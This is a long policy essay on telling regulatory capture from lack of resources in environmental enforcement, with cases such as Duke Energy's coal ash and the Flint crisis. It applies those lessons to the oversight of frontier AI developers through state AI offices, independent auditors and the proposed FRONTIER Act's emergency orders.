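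Comparing lists won't reveal an incident that the company reported to neither state. An auditor with access to the company's internal logs could estimate how many incidents go unreported. The auditor would pick several weeks at random, find every event in those weeks that meets the legal definition, and check which ones the company reported. If the logs contain 20 such events and the company reported 12, its reporting rate is 60 percent. This is the same calculation as *d* in the two-state example, and it would keep a company that looks hard for its own failures from ranking below one that doesn't. The estimate would still depend on complete logs, so the state should require companies to keep them, and the auditor should choose the weeks only after they have passed.

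## Telling regulatory capture from lack of resources

Texas could have issued so few hazardous waste penalties because its agency was short of staff, or because its officials were protecting the companies they oversee. An overseer needs to know which, because more money helps an agency that has too few inspectors but won't make an agency that serves its industry any less lenient. A false accusation of capture is also harmful, because EPA relies on state officials for nearly all its inspections.

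### How an industry comes to sway its regulator

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and gets it run mainly for its own benefit. Only the state can legally force people to do things, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Each firm has a lot at stake in such rules, while each voter loses a few dollars and has little reason to study them.

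Stigler also compared truck weight limits across all the states and found that they were stricter where railroad hauls were short and trucks were a bigger threat to the railroads' business. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that safety could also explain this pattern, because states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that the environmental laws of the 1970s fit Stigler's account badly, because industry opposed them.

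In pollution control, an industry usually wants weaker enforcement rather than new rules that shut out rivals. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call capture of this kind "corrosive" in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). It can happen through control of information alone. An official who has to decide whether a waste pond is safe needs drawings, flow records and an engineer who can explain them, and the firm has all three. Without lying, the firm can answer some questions quickly and others slowly, and after a few years the official mostly knows what the firm chose to explain.

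Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. They meet the same managers every month, pick up their vocabulary and may hope to work for them. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and the officials may not notice it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it is only one interested lawyer's prediction.

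### What would prove it

The law professor David Freeman Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for a stricter definition. Carpenter and Moss offer one. They count regulation as captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could show to be wrong
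- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
- show that the industry meant to cause the move and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose of the statute is one possible measure of it. That works well for water pollution. The Clean Water Act bans discharges without a permit, so a regulator who knowingly lets unpermitted discharges continue is departing from the statute's purpose.

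Weak enforcement can show that policy changed, but not that industry caused the change. A hiring freeze, a misreading of the law or a sincere belief that warnings work could each produce the same low count of fines. Evidence that the industry gained doesn't help either, because lax enforcement saves firms money whatever its cause. Carpenter and Moss compare capture to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim quarrel with his son days earlier, which is enough to make the son a suspect but not to justify convicting him.

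They admit that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Their standard suits a scholar or a court. An overseer can take mild steps on less evidence, since asking for a state's enforcement letters or rechecking twenty of its files doesn't accuse anyone.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or the agency replaced. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer, so evidence of influence is usually a reason to repair an agency.

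### Recorded violations in corrupt states

If state officials favor industry, their states' violation records should change once they take over enforcement from EPA. *Enforcing the Clean Water Act* (Grooms 2015) tested this with an event study, comparing violation rates before and after the year EPA handed each state the water program. The handover made little difference overall, but in states with a long history of corruption, the violation rate fell sharply compared with other states.

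Grooms then tested whether other traits of those states explained the drop, including political ideology, income, the size of government, environmental preferences and the quality of public management, and found that none did. This is evidence against the idea that corrupt states are just poor states, although none of these traits directly measures the number of water inspectors per plant.

The lower recorded violation rate in corrupt states is more likely due to officials catching or recording a smaller share of violations than to factories becoming cleaner.

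Officials could also have loosened the permits. If a plant discharges 40 pounds of a pollutant a day and its limit rises from 30 pounds to 50, even a perfect inspector would no longer find a violation. Plants may also have reduced their pollution. Corruption does not have to mean that factories paid for leniency. A governor who fills inspectors' jobs with campaign workers will get inspectors who miss violations, which is closer to a shortage of skill than to capture by industry.

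River samples would help to separate these explanations. If water below the plants got worse after the handover in corrupt states while recorded violations fell, that would rule out real improvement. Sigman found a small decline in water quality downstream of states that had taken over their permits, but she did not split the states by corruption.

Politicians can also weaken enforcement without any help from industry. Gulen and Myers (2018), in *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, compared 11,398 facilities near the borders between battleground states, which can decide a presidential election, and other states. Between 1976 and 2014, 10.9 percent of the battleground facilities had a violation in a given year, compared with 22.8 percent of those across the border. Comparing each facility with itself as its state's battleground status changed gave a smaller gap of 5.9 percentage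 points.

Nearly all of the effect came from states that ran their own water programs, and Gulen and Myers mainly blame lax EPA oversight of those states. Few states lack such a program, so the comparison with EPA-run states rests on little data. Battleground states also wrote looser permit limits, according to the published version's abstract, as reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is industry capture only if the firms asked for it, because a president or governor might allow it to win votes.

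### Duke Energy's coal ash in North Carolina

Coal ash is what remains after a power plant burns coal, and it contains arsenic, lead and mercury. Duke Energy owned all 14 of North Carolina's coal-fired plants and kept about 108 million tons of ash in the state. Most of the ponds that held it were unlined, next to rivers and behind earth dams that leaked. In December 2012, state inspectors found illegal discharges at the Riverbend plant near Charlotte, including from a drain that someone at the plant had built to carry contaminated water to the Catawba River.

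The next month, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents environmental groups, announced it would sue Duke over ponds near Asheville. A similar notice about Riverbend soon followed (Common Dreams, 2014). Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the state has already sued and is diligently pursuing its case.

The state's environmental agency, then called DENR, sued Duke after the notices arrived and eventually sued over all 14 plants. Earthjustice's *NC Regulators Ding Duke for a Penny Per Toxic Ton* argued that the state's suits shielded Duke from larger penalties and a cleanup order in federal court.

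In July 2013, the state and Duke proposed to settle the Asheville and Riverbend cases for a fine of a little over $99,000. WUNC's *Duke Energy Proposes Settlement Over Coal Ash Pond Leaks* (2013) reported that Duke would also determine the cause and extent of the leaks, including those into the lake that supplies Charlotte's water. The Los Angeles Times' *N.C. wants to nix Duke Energy’s $99,000 settlement for coal ash leaks* noted that the order did not require a cleanup. The governor, Pat McCrory, had worked for Duke for 28 years.

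A judge had not yet signed the settlement on February 2, 2014, when a pipe collapsed beneath an ash pond at another Duke plant, on the Dan River. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Factual Statement*, which Duke later agreed to, about 27 million gallons of wastewater and at least 30,000 tons of ash spilled into the river, and the ash traveled more than 62 miles.

Part of the pipe was sixty-year-old corrugated metal. In 2011 and 2012, Duke's engineers had asked for $20,000 to inspect four pipes by camera, including this one. The plant's manager warned a vice-president that a broken pipe would harm the environment, but the company rejected the request both times. A camera would probably have shown the corrosion.

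The state asked the judge to pause the settlement that month and withdrew from it in March. An agency spokesman told WHQR (2014) that officials had learned things from the spill that might change their decisions. The agency also cited a judge's ruling that it had relied on bad legal advice when it agreed to the deal.

Federal prosecutors charged three Duke companies, which pleaded guilty in 2015 to nine Clean Water Act violations at five plants. Duke agreed to pay about $102 million, according to MarineLink's *Duke Energy Fined for Environmental Violations*. The state agency, renamed DEQ, also got tougher. It fined Duke $25.1 million over groundwater at another plant and later settled for about $20 million. It fined Duke $6.8 million for the spill and accepted $6 million (North Carolina DEQ, 2016).

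### Capture, scarcity or a mistake

Duke fought the groundwater fine by citing a 2011 state policy memo on how to treat older plants. North Carolina DEQ's *Coal Ash Enforcement* reports that messages between Duke and the administration of the previous governor, Beverly Perdue, came to light during the case and showed that officials had meant the memo to favor corrective action over fines. The state rescinded the memo in September 2015.

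| Fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| In early 2014, the state still hadn't decided permit applications from 2006 and 2010 | Scarcity, though the delay also let Duke carry on as before |
| State inspectors found illegal discharges in late 2012 and early 2013 | The agency had enough staff to detect the problem |
| The state sued only after citizens gave notice | Capture, if the aim was to block their suits |
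| The proposed fine was $99,000, with no cleanup | Capture or legal error |
| The governor had worked for Duke for 28 years | A possible motive |
| Duke and state officials discussed a memo that favored repairs over fines | Capture |
| Duke gave the state full data on its leaks only after the spill | Dependence on the firm's information |

Lack of resources explains the late permits better than it explains the lawsuits. An agency with too few lawyers has good reason to let someone else sue, but this agency took on cases at all 14 plants. It could reply that the law gives states the main responsibility for enforcement, and that one statewide case is more orderly than several private ones. The $99,000 fine is harder to defend. A state's maximum fine must be at least $5,000 a day. At that rate, $99,000 covers about 20 days of a single violation, and the illegal discharge at Asheville had gone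 on for more than two years.

The evidence of capture is stronger for the 2011 memo than for the 2013 settlement. The memo evidence includes messages between the company and officials, and a policy change in the company's favor. That account comes from the agency under the next governor, which had reason to blame the previous administration. The public evidence on the settlement is mostly its timing, the small fine and Governor McCrory's old job. His career can't explain the memo, which predates his election.

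The spill is weaker evidence about the state than the headlines implied. The settlement covered other plants. From 1991 on, reports by Duke's outside inspectors wrongly described the whole pipe as concrete, and an EPA contractor who visited in 2009 saw clear water coming out of it. Even an honest, well-funded state inspector could have missed the danger.

### Help first, fines later

Many regulators would defend the principle behind the 2011 memo. A firm that breaks a rule often doesn't understand it or lacks the right equipment, and an inspector who explains the fix may end the pollution faster than a lawsuit would. A firm that expects help is also more likely to report its own mistakes. Reiss (2014) argues that calling close relations between regulators and industry "capture" prejudges them as bad and hides their benefits. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992)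 gives the best-known version of the policy, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves step by step to heavier penalties if the firm doesn't respond.

The evidence supports penalties more clearly than persuasion. In a summary for the University of Virginia's Darden School, the economist Jay Shimshack concludes that phone calls and warning letters have little effect on compliance with the Clean Water Act. Fines reduce pollution at the plant that pays them and at others in the same state, and some plants cut their discharges well below the legal limit. The effects of cooperative and voluntary programs are much less clear. Shimshack also cites a study he co-wrote, which found that fines in one state led similar plants in nearby states to pollute more, so a lenient state may end up with some of the pollution that its neighbors prevent.

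That evidence compares tools one at a time, so it doesn't directly test a regulator that always offers help and then reliably fines firms that ignore it. Such a regulator would send many warning letters, and a researcher who looked only at the letters could mistake the policy for weakness.

To tell cooperation from capture, an overseer can look at how an agency treats firms that still don't comply after it has tried to help them. Suppose an agency sends 100 warnings and 60 firms fix the problem. If it fines 35 of the other 40, it is following its policy. If it fines two small firms and excuses 38, including every large employer, it should have to explain why. A firm that can't afford repairs also needs different treatment from one that won't make them. California sets minimum penalties of $3,000 for certain water violations but lets small communities in financial hardship spend the money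 on compliance instead.

### Safeguards

The Clean Water Act limits financial ties between permit holders and the people who approve permits. No member of a state permit board may receive a significant share of their income from permit holders or applicants, or have done so in the previous two years. EPA's rules define "significant" as 10 percent of gross income in a year, or 50 percent if the income is a pension paid to someone over 60. The same limit applies to any individual official who can approve permits. But governors don't usually sign permits, so the rule would not have stopped McCrory from appointing the people who did.

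Open records matter more for proving capture than any enforcement statistic. The best evidence in North Carolina was correspondence, which came out through litigation and the environmental groups' lawyers. A state can reasonably keep audit reports out of public records, as New York's bill would, but it shouldn't keep letters about the size of a fine secret. A state AI office could publish a log of its meetings with developers and release its correspondence about each penalty once the case closes.

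Cooling-off periods stop an official from deciding a firm's case and joining its staff a few months later. They can also discourage people from taking the job. A state AI office that refused anyone who had earned money from a developer in the past two years would exclude many of the people able to do the work. It could instead require new staff to sell their shares and bar them from working on their old employer's files for two years. If the office oversaw five developers, each new hire could still work on the other four.

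Citizens can act when officials won't. Holleman (2018), a lawyer for environmental groups, told a Senate committee that state and federal agencies in the Southeast had repeatedly failed to act on pollution that citizens took to court. In *Three Essays On Enforcement and Compliance with Water Regulation* (2013), Grooms and Laura Grant found fewer of the most serious violations in places with more nonprofit water groups, but also fewer state inspections and no change in fines. The groups seem to have pressed firms directly, and officials seem to have relied on the groups to keep watch.

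Citizen groups would have less evidence about AI developers than about polluters, because frontier AI has nothing like a river that volunteers can sample. A legislature could still let anyone send the attorney general a documented complaint about a developer and require the attorney general to answer publicly within 60 days. That would reveal inaction without opening the courts to every complaint. If citizens can sue, the law should not let a state block their suits with a settlement that doesn't fix the problem.

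### Developers and officials in AI oversight

California's income depends heavily on a few AI companies, which gives its officials a motive for leniency. Evidence of capture would come from comparing how they treat different firms. If the attorney general fined a small out-of-state developer for filing a report five days late but excused three large local developers for the same delay, that would be worth investigating, especially if Illinois pursued the large developers over the same incidents. Proof of capture would also require something like a message in which a company asked for leniency, and a decision that resulted from it. If California excused everyone, a shortage of lawyers would be the more likely explanation.

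Regulators will need developers to explain their frontier models, so meetings for that purpose are ordinary work. A regulator can still measure how much it defers to a company. Before each meeting, its evaluator writes down a provisional judgment, and afterwards records any change and the new evidence for it. If evaluators revise 12 of 20 judgments, 11 of them in the company's favor, and record new evidence for only three, the regulator is probably taking the company's word. This would count as capture only if the company was deliberately steering the regulator away from its duty, for example by withholding unfavorable test results.

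Companies and advocates are also helping shape the audit laws. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third parties to assess AI developers.

OpenAI could have public-spirited reasons for this, or it could prefer one federal system to three state ones, since the July version then before Congress would have limited state rules. Under Stigler's theory, an audit requirement could also serve to keep out new competitors, but that explanation is weak because the bill's spending and revenue thresholds exempt small developers.

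A better test is to compare successive drafts with the bill's stated aim of adequately reducing catastrophic risk. If the industry had captured the process, we would expect changes that consistently favor it, and the November revision doesn't fit that pattern. Developers might have wanted the revision to lack binding federal safety standards, but they probably wouldn't have asked for a regulator that can block their models. To prove that capture produced a particular clause, a critic would need to show that the clause weakened the bill's protection and that the sponsors adopted it because a company pressed them to.

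The nonprofit Fathom promotes a model of oversight by independent verifiers. It sponsored California's SB 813 and welcomed the FRONTIER Act, both of which rely on that model. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including the frontier labs, and it wants the government to have more power to make companies fix safety gaps early. A group working for the developers would not take that position. But Fathom would have a financial interest if it or its staff later ran a licensed verifier. Verifiers gain from laws that require audits, and licensed verifiers also gain from rules that make it hard for rivals to get a license.

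In January 2026, the California Senate's floor analysis of SB 813 listed Fathom and 21 individuals in support. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, but also the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Consumer Attorneys of California. Because both business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill, it doesn't look like a case of regulatory capture by industry.

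Lobbying records do little to distinguish capture from lack of resources. Meta's filing for early 2025, listed by the California Target Book, names SB 813 among 15 bills and gives no position on any of them. A more useful disclosure rule would require lobbyists to file the wording they proposed and would-be auditors to state that they hope to sell audits.

### Federal capture and changes of policy

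Moving oversight to Washington doesn't remove the risk of capture. Stigler noted that the federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. They treat such preemption as a possible form of corrosive capture, because it removes a stricter regulator without Congress having to pass a weaker law. A single federal AI office would give developers only one agency to win over, which is another reason to let states keep their own rules.

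An elected government may also decide openly that it wants less regulation. If Illinois legislators voted to raise the revenue threshold in SB 315 from $500 million to $5 billion, critics could call the change reckless, but voters could see who had made it and vote them out. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved in this way is less likely to be capture than a retreat inside an agency. But an industry can also capture a legislature, so an election doesn't settle the question. A deep budget cut can be an open political choice too, and it causes a real shortage of inspectors whatever the motive.

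An office that stops enforcing a rule that still applies is more suspicious. The law could require an AI regulator to publish any general decision not to enforce a duty, with its reasons and a list of the companies it consulted. Under a similar requirement, North Carolina would have had to publish its 2011 memo. Citizens could then have challenged the policy, and they would have known about Duke's part in it three years before the spill.

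## Using federal power when a state or auditor fails

Publishing a state's lenient policies helps only if someone can act on them. In environmental law, that is usually EPA, which has seven main ways to step in when a state doesn't do its job. They range from a critical review, which the state can ignore, to taking back the state's whole program, which EPA has almost never done.

| Tool | What triggers it | How often EPA uses it | Main cost |
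|---|---|---|---|
| Review findings | A weak result in a periodic review | Routinely | Staff time, and the state may not respond |
| Grant conditions | A state misses a commitment or lacks an adequate air plan | Conditions are routine, but EPA rarely withholds money | Less money for a program that is already struggling |
| Objection to a permit | A draft permit falls short of federal law | Seldom, given the number of permits | Staff to read drafts and perhaps write the permit |
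| Overfiling | A state does nothing or settles too cheaply | Rarely | A full legal case and an angry state |
| Emergency order | An imminent danger that the state has not dealt with | Rarely | Gathering evidence fast, and a public rebuke to the state |
| Federal plan | A state has no adequate rules for an air pollutant | Occasionally | EPA writes the rules and often the permits |
| Withdrawal | A state program no longer meets federal requirements | Almost never | EPA runs the program itself |

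EPA's reviews under the State Review Framework produce recommendations with deadlines, but a state that misses a deadline faces no automatic penalty. Withholding money is a stronger measure, but it can backfire. If EPA withholds a water grant because Ohio inspected too few plants, Ohio can afford fewer inspectors.

The Clean Air Act avoids this problem by threatening a state's federal highway money. If a state fails to submit an adequate plan for meeting an air standard and doesn't correct the failure within 18 months, new or expanding factories in the affected area must remove two tons of pollution elsewhere for every ton they add. Six months later, the state starts to lose the highway money. EPA has started this countdown many times, and states have nearly always fixed their plans before the highway money stopped.

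Objecting to a permit is easy because the plant has not yet begun the discharge, and the company wants its permit, so it has a reason to press the state to fix it. For the largest air polluters, EPA has 45 days to object to a permit the state proposes. If it doesn't, anyone who commented on the draft then has 60 days to petition EPA to object, so the public can challenge a flawed permit that EPA missed.

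### Suing a company the state has already dealt with

Overfiling is a federal case against a violator whom the state has already dealt with. It lets EPA correct a single bad state decision without changing the rest of the state's program. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA can notify the state and the company of a violation. If the state hasn't begun appropriate enforcement within 30 days, the Act directs EPA to issue an order or sue. Courts have mostly read this as leaving EPA a choice, so citizens can't force it to act.

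For hazardous waste, federal appeals courts disagree about whether EPA may overfile at all. In *Harmon Industries v. Browner* (1999), maintenance workers at a Missouri circuit board assembler had thrown used solvent out the back door until 1987. When managers found out, they stopped the practice and told the state, which supervised the cleanup and agreed not to seek a fine. A state court approved the deal in 1993. EPA had meanwhile brought its own case, seeking more than $2.3 million, and an administrative judge imposed a fine of $586,716.

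The Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri and six other states, threw out the fine. The hazardous waste law lets an authorized state run its program "in lieu of" the federal one and gives the state's actions the same force as EPA's. The court took this to include enforcement and concluded that EPA could act only if the state did nothing or if EPA first withdrew the state's authorization. It also held that the state settlement bound EPA as if EPA had been a party to it.

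Three years later, the Tenth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Power Engineering*, a case against a Denver metal-finishing company that had contaminated groundwater with chromium. Colorado had ordered a cleanup and imposed a fine of more than $1 million, but it had not made the company set aside money for closing and cleaning the site. EPA sued for about $2.1 million in financial guarantees. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted EPA's view that "in lieu of" determined whose rules applied but left EPA the power to enforce them.

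That decision relied on a doctrine requiring courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024 but left in place the decisions that had relied on it. An appeals court facing the question for the first time would have to interpret the law for itself. EPA has a stronger legal position on water permits, because the Clean Water Act expressly preserves its enforcement power.

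Under the *Harmon* rule, a token state settlement can protect a polluter from a serious federal penalty, unless EPA is prepared to take over the state's whole program. Under the *Power Engineering* rule, a company that reports its own violation and settles with the state may have to pay again. A new law could reduce both risks by allowing a federal case within a year of a state settlement if the state recovered less than the company had saved by breaking the rules, and by deducting what the company had already paid from any federal penalty.

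### Why EPA almost never takes a program back

EPA has never withdrawn a state's entire water-permit program. States know that EPA might not have the staff to run one, since the people with the most experience would still work for the state. If EPA took over, the state would lose its federal grant and its control over permits, but a governor who disliked the program might be glad to stop paying for it. Plants would probably see fewer inspectors during the changeover.

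The threat to withdraw a state's authority is more useful when citizens raise it. In 2007, environmental groups asked EPA to take back Iowa's water program because the state was neglecting pollution from large livestock farms. EPA investigated and reported serious gaps in 2012, and the next year Iowa agreed to a farm inspection program. The petition led to this agreement without a withdrawal, but it took six years.

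EPA has also withdrawn part of a program. California law used to exempt farms from air permits, even farms large enough to need one under the Clean Air Act. In 2002, EPA withdrew its approval of 34 California air districts' permit programs for these farms and began to run that part of the programs itself. California repealed the exemption the following year. EPA could carry out the threat of withdrawal because it had to take over only a small part of the state's work, and because the state could end the takeover by changing a single law.

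Citizens can also bypass EPA and sue the polluter, as environmental groups set out to do with Duke Energy. Since a 1987 Supreme Court decision, they can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are entirely in the past. Any fine goes to the US Treasury, although a court can make the polluter pay the citizens' legal costs. A group needs money, a member whom the pollution affects, and evidence, which in Clean Water Act cases it can often get from the company's own published discharge reports.

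### Texas and greenhouse-gas permits

A federal plan replaces one part of a state's air program. EPA used one after it decided that large new industrial plants would need greenhouse gas permits starting January 2, 2011. Thirteen states' air rules didn't cover these gases. Most agreed to change their rules or accepted temporary federal permitting, but Texas refused. Its environmental agency and attorney general wrote to EPA in August 2010 that the state had neither the authority nor the intention to issue such permits.

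Without a permit, a company could not legally begin building a large new plant. In late December 2010, EPA said it had been wrong to approve the relevant part of Texas's air plan years earlier. It partly disapproved that part and put a federal plan in its place. Texas went to court, but judges refused to block the federal plan while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2013 because Texas had not shown that EPA's action harmed it.

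EPA's regional office in Dallas then had to review greenhouse-gas permits for the state with the country's largest petrochemical industry. It issued its first permit, for a power plant, in November 2011. Companies needed one permit from EPA for greenhouse gases and another from Texas for everything else. Because the EPA permit was a federal decision, it also required a check for effects on endangered species, which a state permit did not.

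The delay and duplication bothered the industries Texas had set out to protect, and companies asked the legislature to have the state take over permitting. A 2013 state law let the Texas agency issue the permits, and EPA approved the change in November 2014, after almost four years of federal permitting. Federal permitting worked because it covered one group of pollutants, EPA had staff in the region, and the companies that needed permits had more influence in Austin than EPA did.

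An AI regulator could not count on that kind of pressure. Companies in Texas needed a permit to build, but an AI developer whose state ignores a bad audit gains from the delay, unless federal law stops the developer from releasing its next model until someone has dealt with the audit.

### The watch list

EPA also had an informal tool, the one with the best evidence behind it. In the 2000s, it began keeping a monthly list of plants that were violating the Clean Air Act while state and federal officials took no formal action. A plant qualified if it had serious or chronic violations and had faced no formal enforcement for at least 270 days after they were discovered, according to EPA officials interviewed by the Center for Public Integrity. EPA intended the list for its own staff and for discussions with state and local agencies.

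In late 2011 the Center for Public Integrity published a version of EPA's Clean Air Act watch list with 464 plants. A newer version, dated September 2011, had 383, about a quarter of the more than 1,600 plants that EPA classed as high-priority violators, according to the Center's *Many Americans left behind in the quest for cleaner air*. EPA then began publishing the list itself. Its *Nov 2012 CAA Watch List* (2012) gives the name and address of each plant, including oil refineries and a Costco in San Jose.

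Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, used the list as a natural experiment, studying a plant's first appearance on the internal list and the unexpected public release of the names. The average probability of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after a plant joined the list, and by 15 to 23 points after the release. A plant that would otherwise have been in violation half the time would, after a 20-point fall, be in violation 30 percent of the time.

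The public release drew national press coverage, so the second figure probably reflects the effect of reporters and worried neighbors as well as the list. Plants also went on the list when their records were at their worst, so some might have improved anyway. Still, publishing the list cost almost nothing compared with a lawsuit.

The list also affected state regulators. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) examined how regulators behaved as a plant approached the criteria for listing. The average state regulator seems to have acted to keep its plants off the list, and enforcement changed more in Texas than in California. EPA therefore got states to do more without using its formal powers, which it rarely uses, according to the study.

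A state could keep a plant off the list by taking any formal action before day 270, even a weak one. For that reason, a published list of neglected cases should also give the size of the penalty. The list also depended on the violations that states and EPA had recorded, so it could not embarrass a state that never found violations. EPA has since stopped using it.

Publicity probably works better when a penalty might follow. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, studied an unexpected increase in Florida's penalties for plants with priority violations. Plants across the state cut emissions and improved compliance, including those not yet facing the higher penalties. Ruckelshaus's "gorilla in the closet," the threat of federal enforcement, works in much the same way, as long as companies believe it might be used.

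### Seven months in Flint

In April 2014, Flint began drawing its water from the Flint River without treating it to protect the pipes from corrosion, and lead from the pipes got into the water. In February 2015, Michigan told EPA's regional office that the city was treating the water for corrosion. In April, the state admitted that the city wasn't. In June, Miguel Del Toral, a drinking-water specialist in the regional office, wrote a memo warning about the missing treatment and the high lead levels in one family's home.

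The Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA issue an emergency order when state and local authorities have not acted to protect people from contamination that may present an imminent and substantial danger to health. EPA issued one for Flint on January 21, 2016, three months after the city had gone back to its old water supply.

EPA's inspector general concluded that the regional office had both the authority and enough information to issue the order in June 2015, seven months before it did. The region's managers believed the steps Michigan was taking legally prevented them from acting, but EPA's 1991 guidance allowed an order when a state's response was inadequate. Meanwhile, the region and the state argued over whether the federal lead rule required treatment immediately or only after two six-month rounds of testing. EPA headquarters did not settle the question until November.

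The inspector general's 2018 report, *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis*, traced the delay to how EPA managed its oversight. The regional office had not made clear who was responsible for what, had no adequate procedure for judging how serious a risk was, communicated poorly, and did not use its oversight tools early enough. The inspector general recommended better training and a system for spotting and escalating such cases. Better procedures alone might not have been enough, because issuing an EPA order would also have meant publicly declaring that Michigan had failed.

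The federal agency could step in only if the state had not acted, and this condition made it easier to hesitate. Michigan was holding meetings and taking samples, so it was harder to tell whether the condition was met than if the state had done nothing. A law could instead base federal action on whether the state's plan will end the danger by a given date. A fixed date would force the agency to make a decision, even if it decided to wait.

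### A backstop with less money

A federal agency is supposed to help when a state runs short of staff or loses interest, but the same recession or election can weaken both. Suppose a state agency and EPA each fail in one year out of ten. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one year out of a hundred. If EPA fails in half of the years when the state does, both fail in one year out of twenty, five times as often.

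The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut EPA's funding by more than half, from about $9.1 billion to $4.2 billion. Congress gave EPA about $8.8 billion, but the agency still shrank. In July 2025 it announced that its workforce would fall 23 percent, from 16,155 at the start of the year to 12,448.

Federal lawsuits fell much further. The Environmental Integrity Project counted 16 civil cases that the Justice Department filed on EPA's behalf in the first year of President Trump's second term, compared with 86 in the first year of his first term and 127 in the first year of President Obama's second. The 2025 figure was 76 percent below that of President Biden's first year. The group called the decline a collapse in enforcement.

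EPA's leaders present the change as a choice of method. In December 2025, the agency's enforcement office told staff to follow a "compliance first" approach, which favors quickly returning companies to compliance over long litigation. EPA handles most cases out of court, so the number of lawsuits measures only part of its enforcement. A quick agreement that stops a leak this month may also be better than a court judgment in four years.

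Fewer lawsuits would matter less if companies were complying anyway, but showing that would take pollution measurements, not just more signed agreements. The Clean Water Act studies that Jay Shimshack reviewed also suggest that fines reduce pollution and that warning letters do little. A preference for cooperation also makes the threat of overfiling less believable, because overfiling is meant to be harsher than the state's own enforcement.

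Federal AI oversight could have the same weakness. The July FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of their registration. Licensing auditors and preparing emergency orders would depend on money that Congress appropriates each year.

### Emergency orders for AI models

The July bill, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the model's development, release or use inside the company, and would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

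An order would come in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

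These limits would protect developers from an order that outlasts the danger, which matters when a model may be obsolete within a year. They would also require the Secretary to work at a speed EPA rarely achieves. In Flint, EPA took seven months to make a single decision. The Secretary would have about six weeks to turn a preliminary judgment into findings that could survive in court, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

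The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the June draft, called it a serious problem that the government had used powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. An exclusive procedure would fix that, but if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could. The Secretary "may" issue an order but would not have to, and the bill would not let citizens sue.

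### What the auditor must report

The Secretary would often learn of a danger from an IVO, which would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the very largest developers must hire IVOs, and the bill does not put this reporting duty on the auditors who do yearly compliance checks at smaller developers.

The 72 hours would begin when the IVO reached its conclusion, so an IVO could take six weeks to reach one and still meet the deadline. The bill has a better rule for developers' own incident reports, where the clock starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The same trigger would suit auditors.

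The Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. It would have to revoke the license of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

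Without immunity, one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and few groups could replace it. But immunity removes damages from *L*, the term in the earlier inequality for what an auditor loses when someone exposes a lenient report. The auditor then has little at stake except its license. Insurers would also have less reason to ask how carefully an IVO works.

Flint's residents and one EPA specialist raised the alarm before EPA's managers acted, so it matters who can report problems to the regulator. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Under the bill, members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the department would be required to read only developers' reports.

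### State attorneys general as a second enforcer

The July bill would also let states act if the federal government did not. A state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports, audit results and referrals from IVOs. The state could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day for each violation, or ask a court to order compliance. It would have to notify the US attorney general first but wouldn't need permission.

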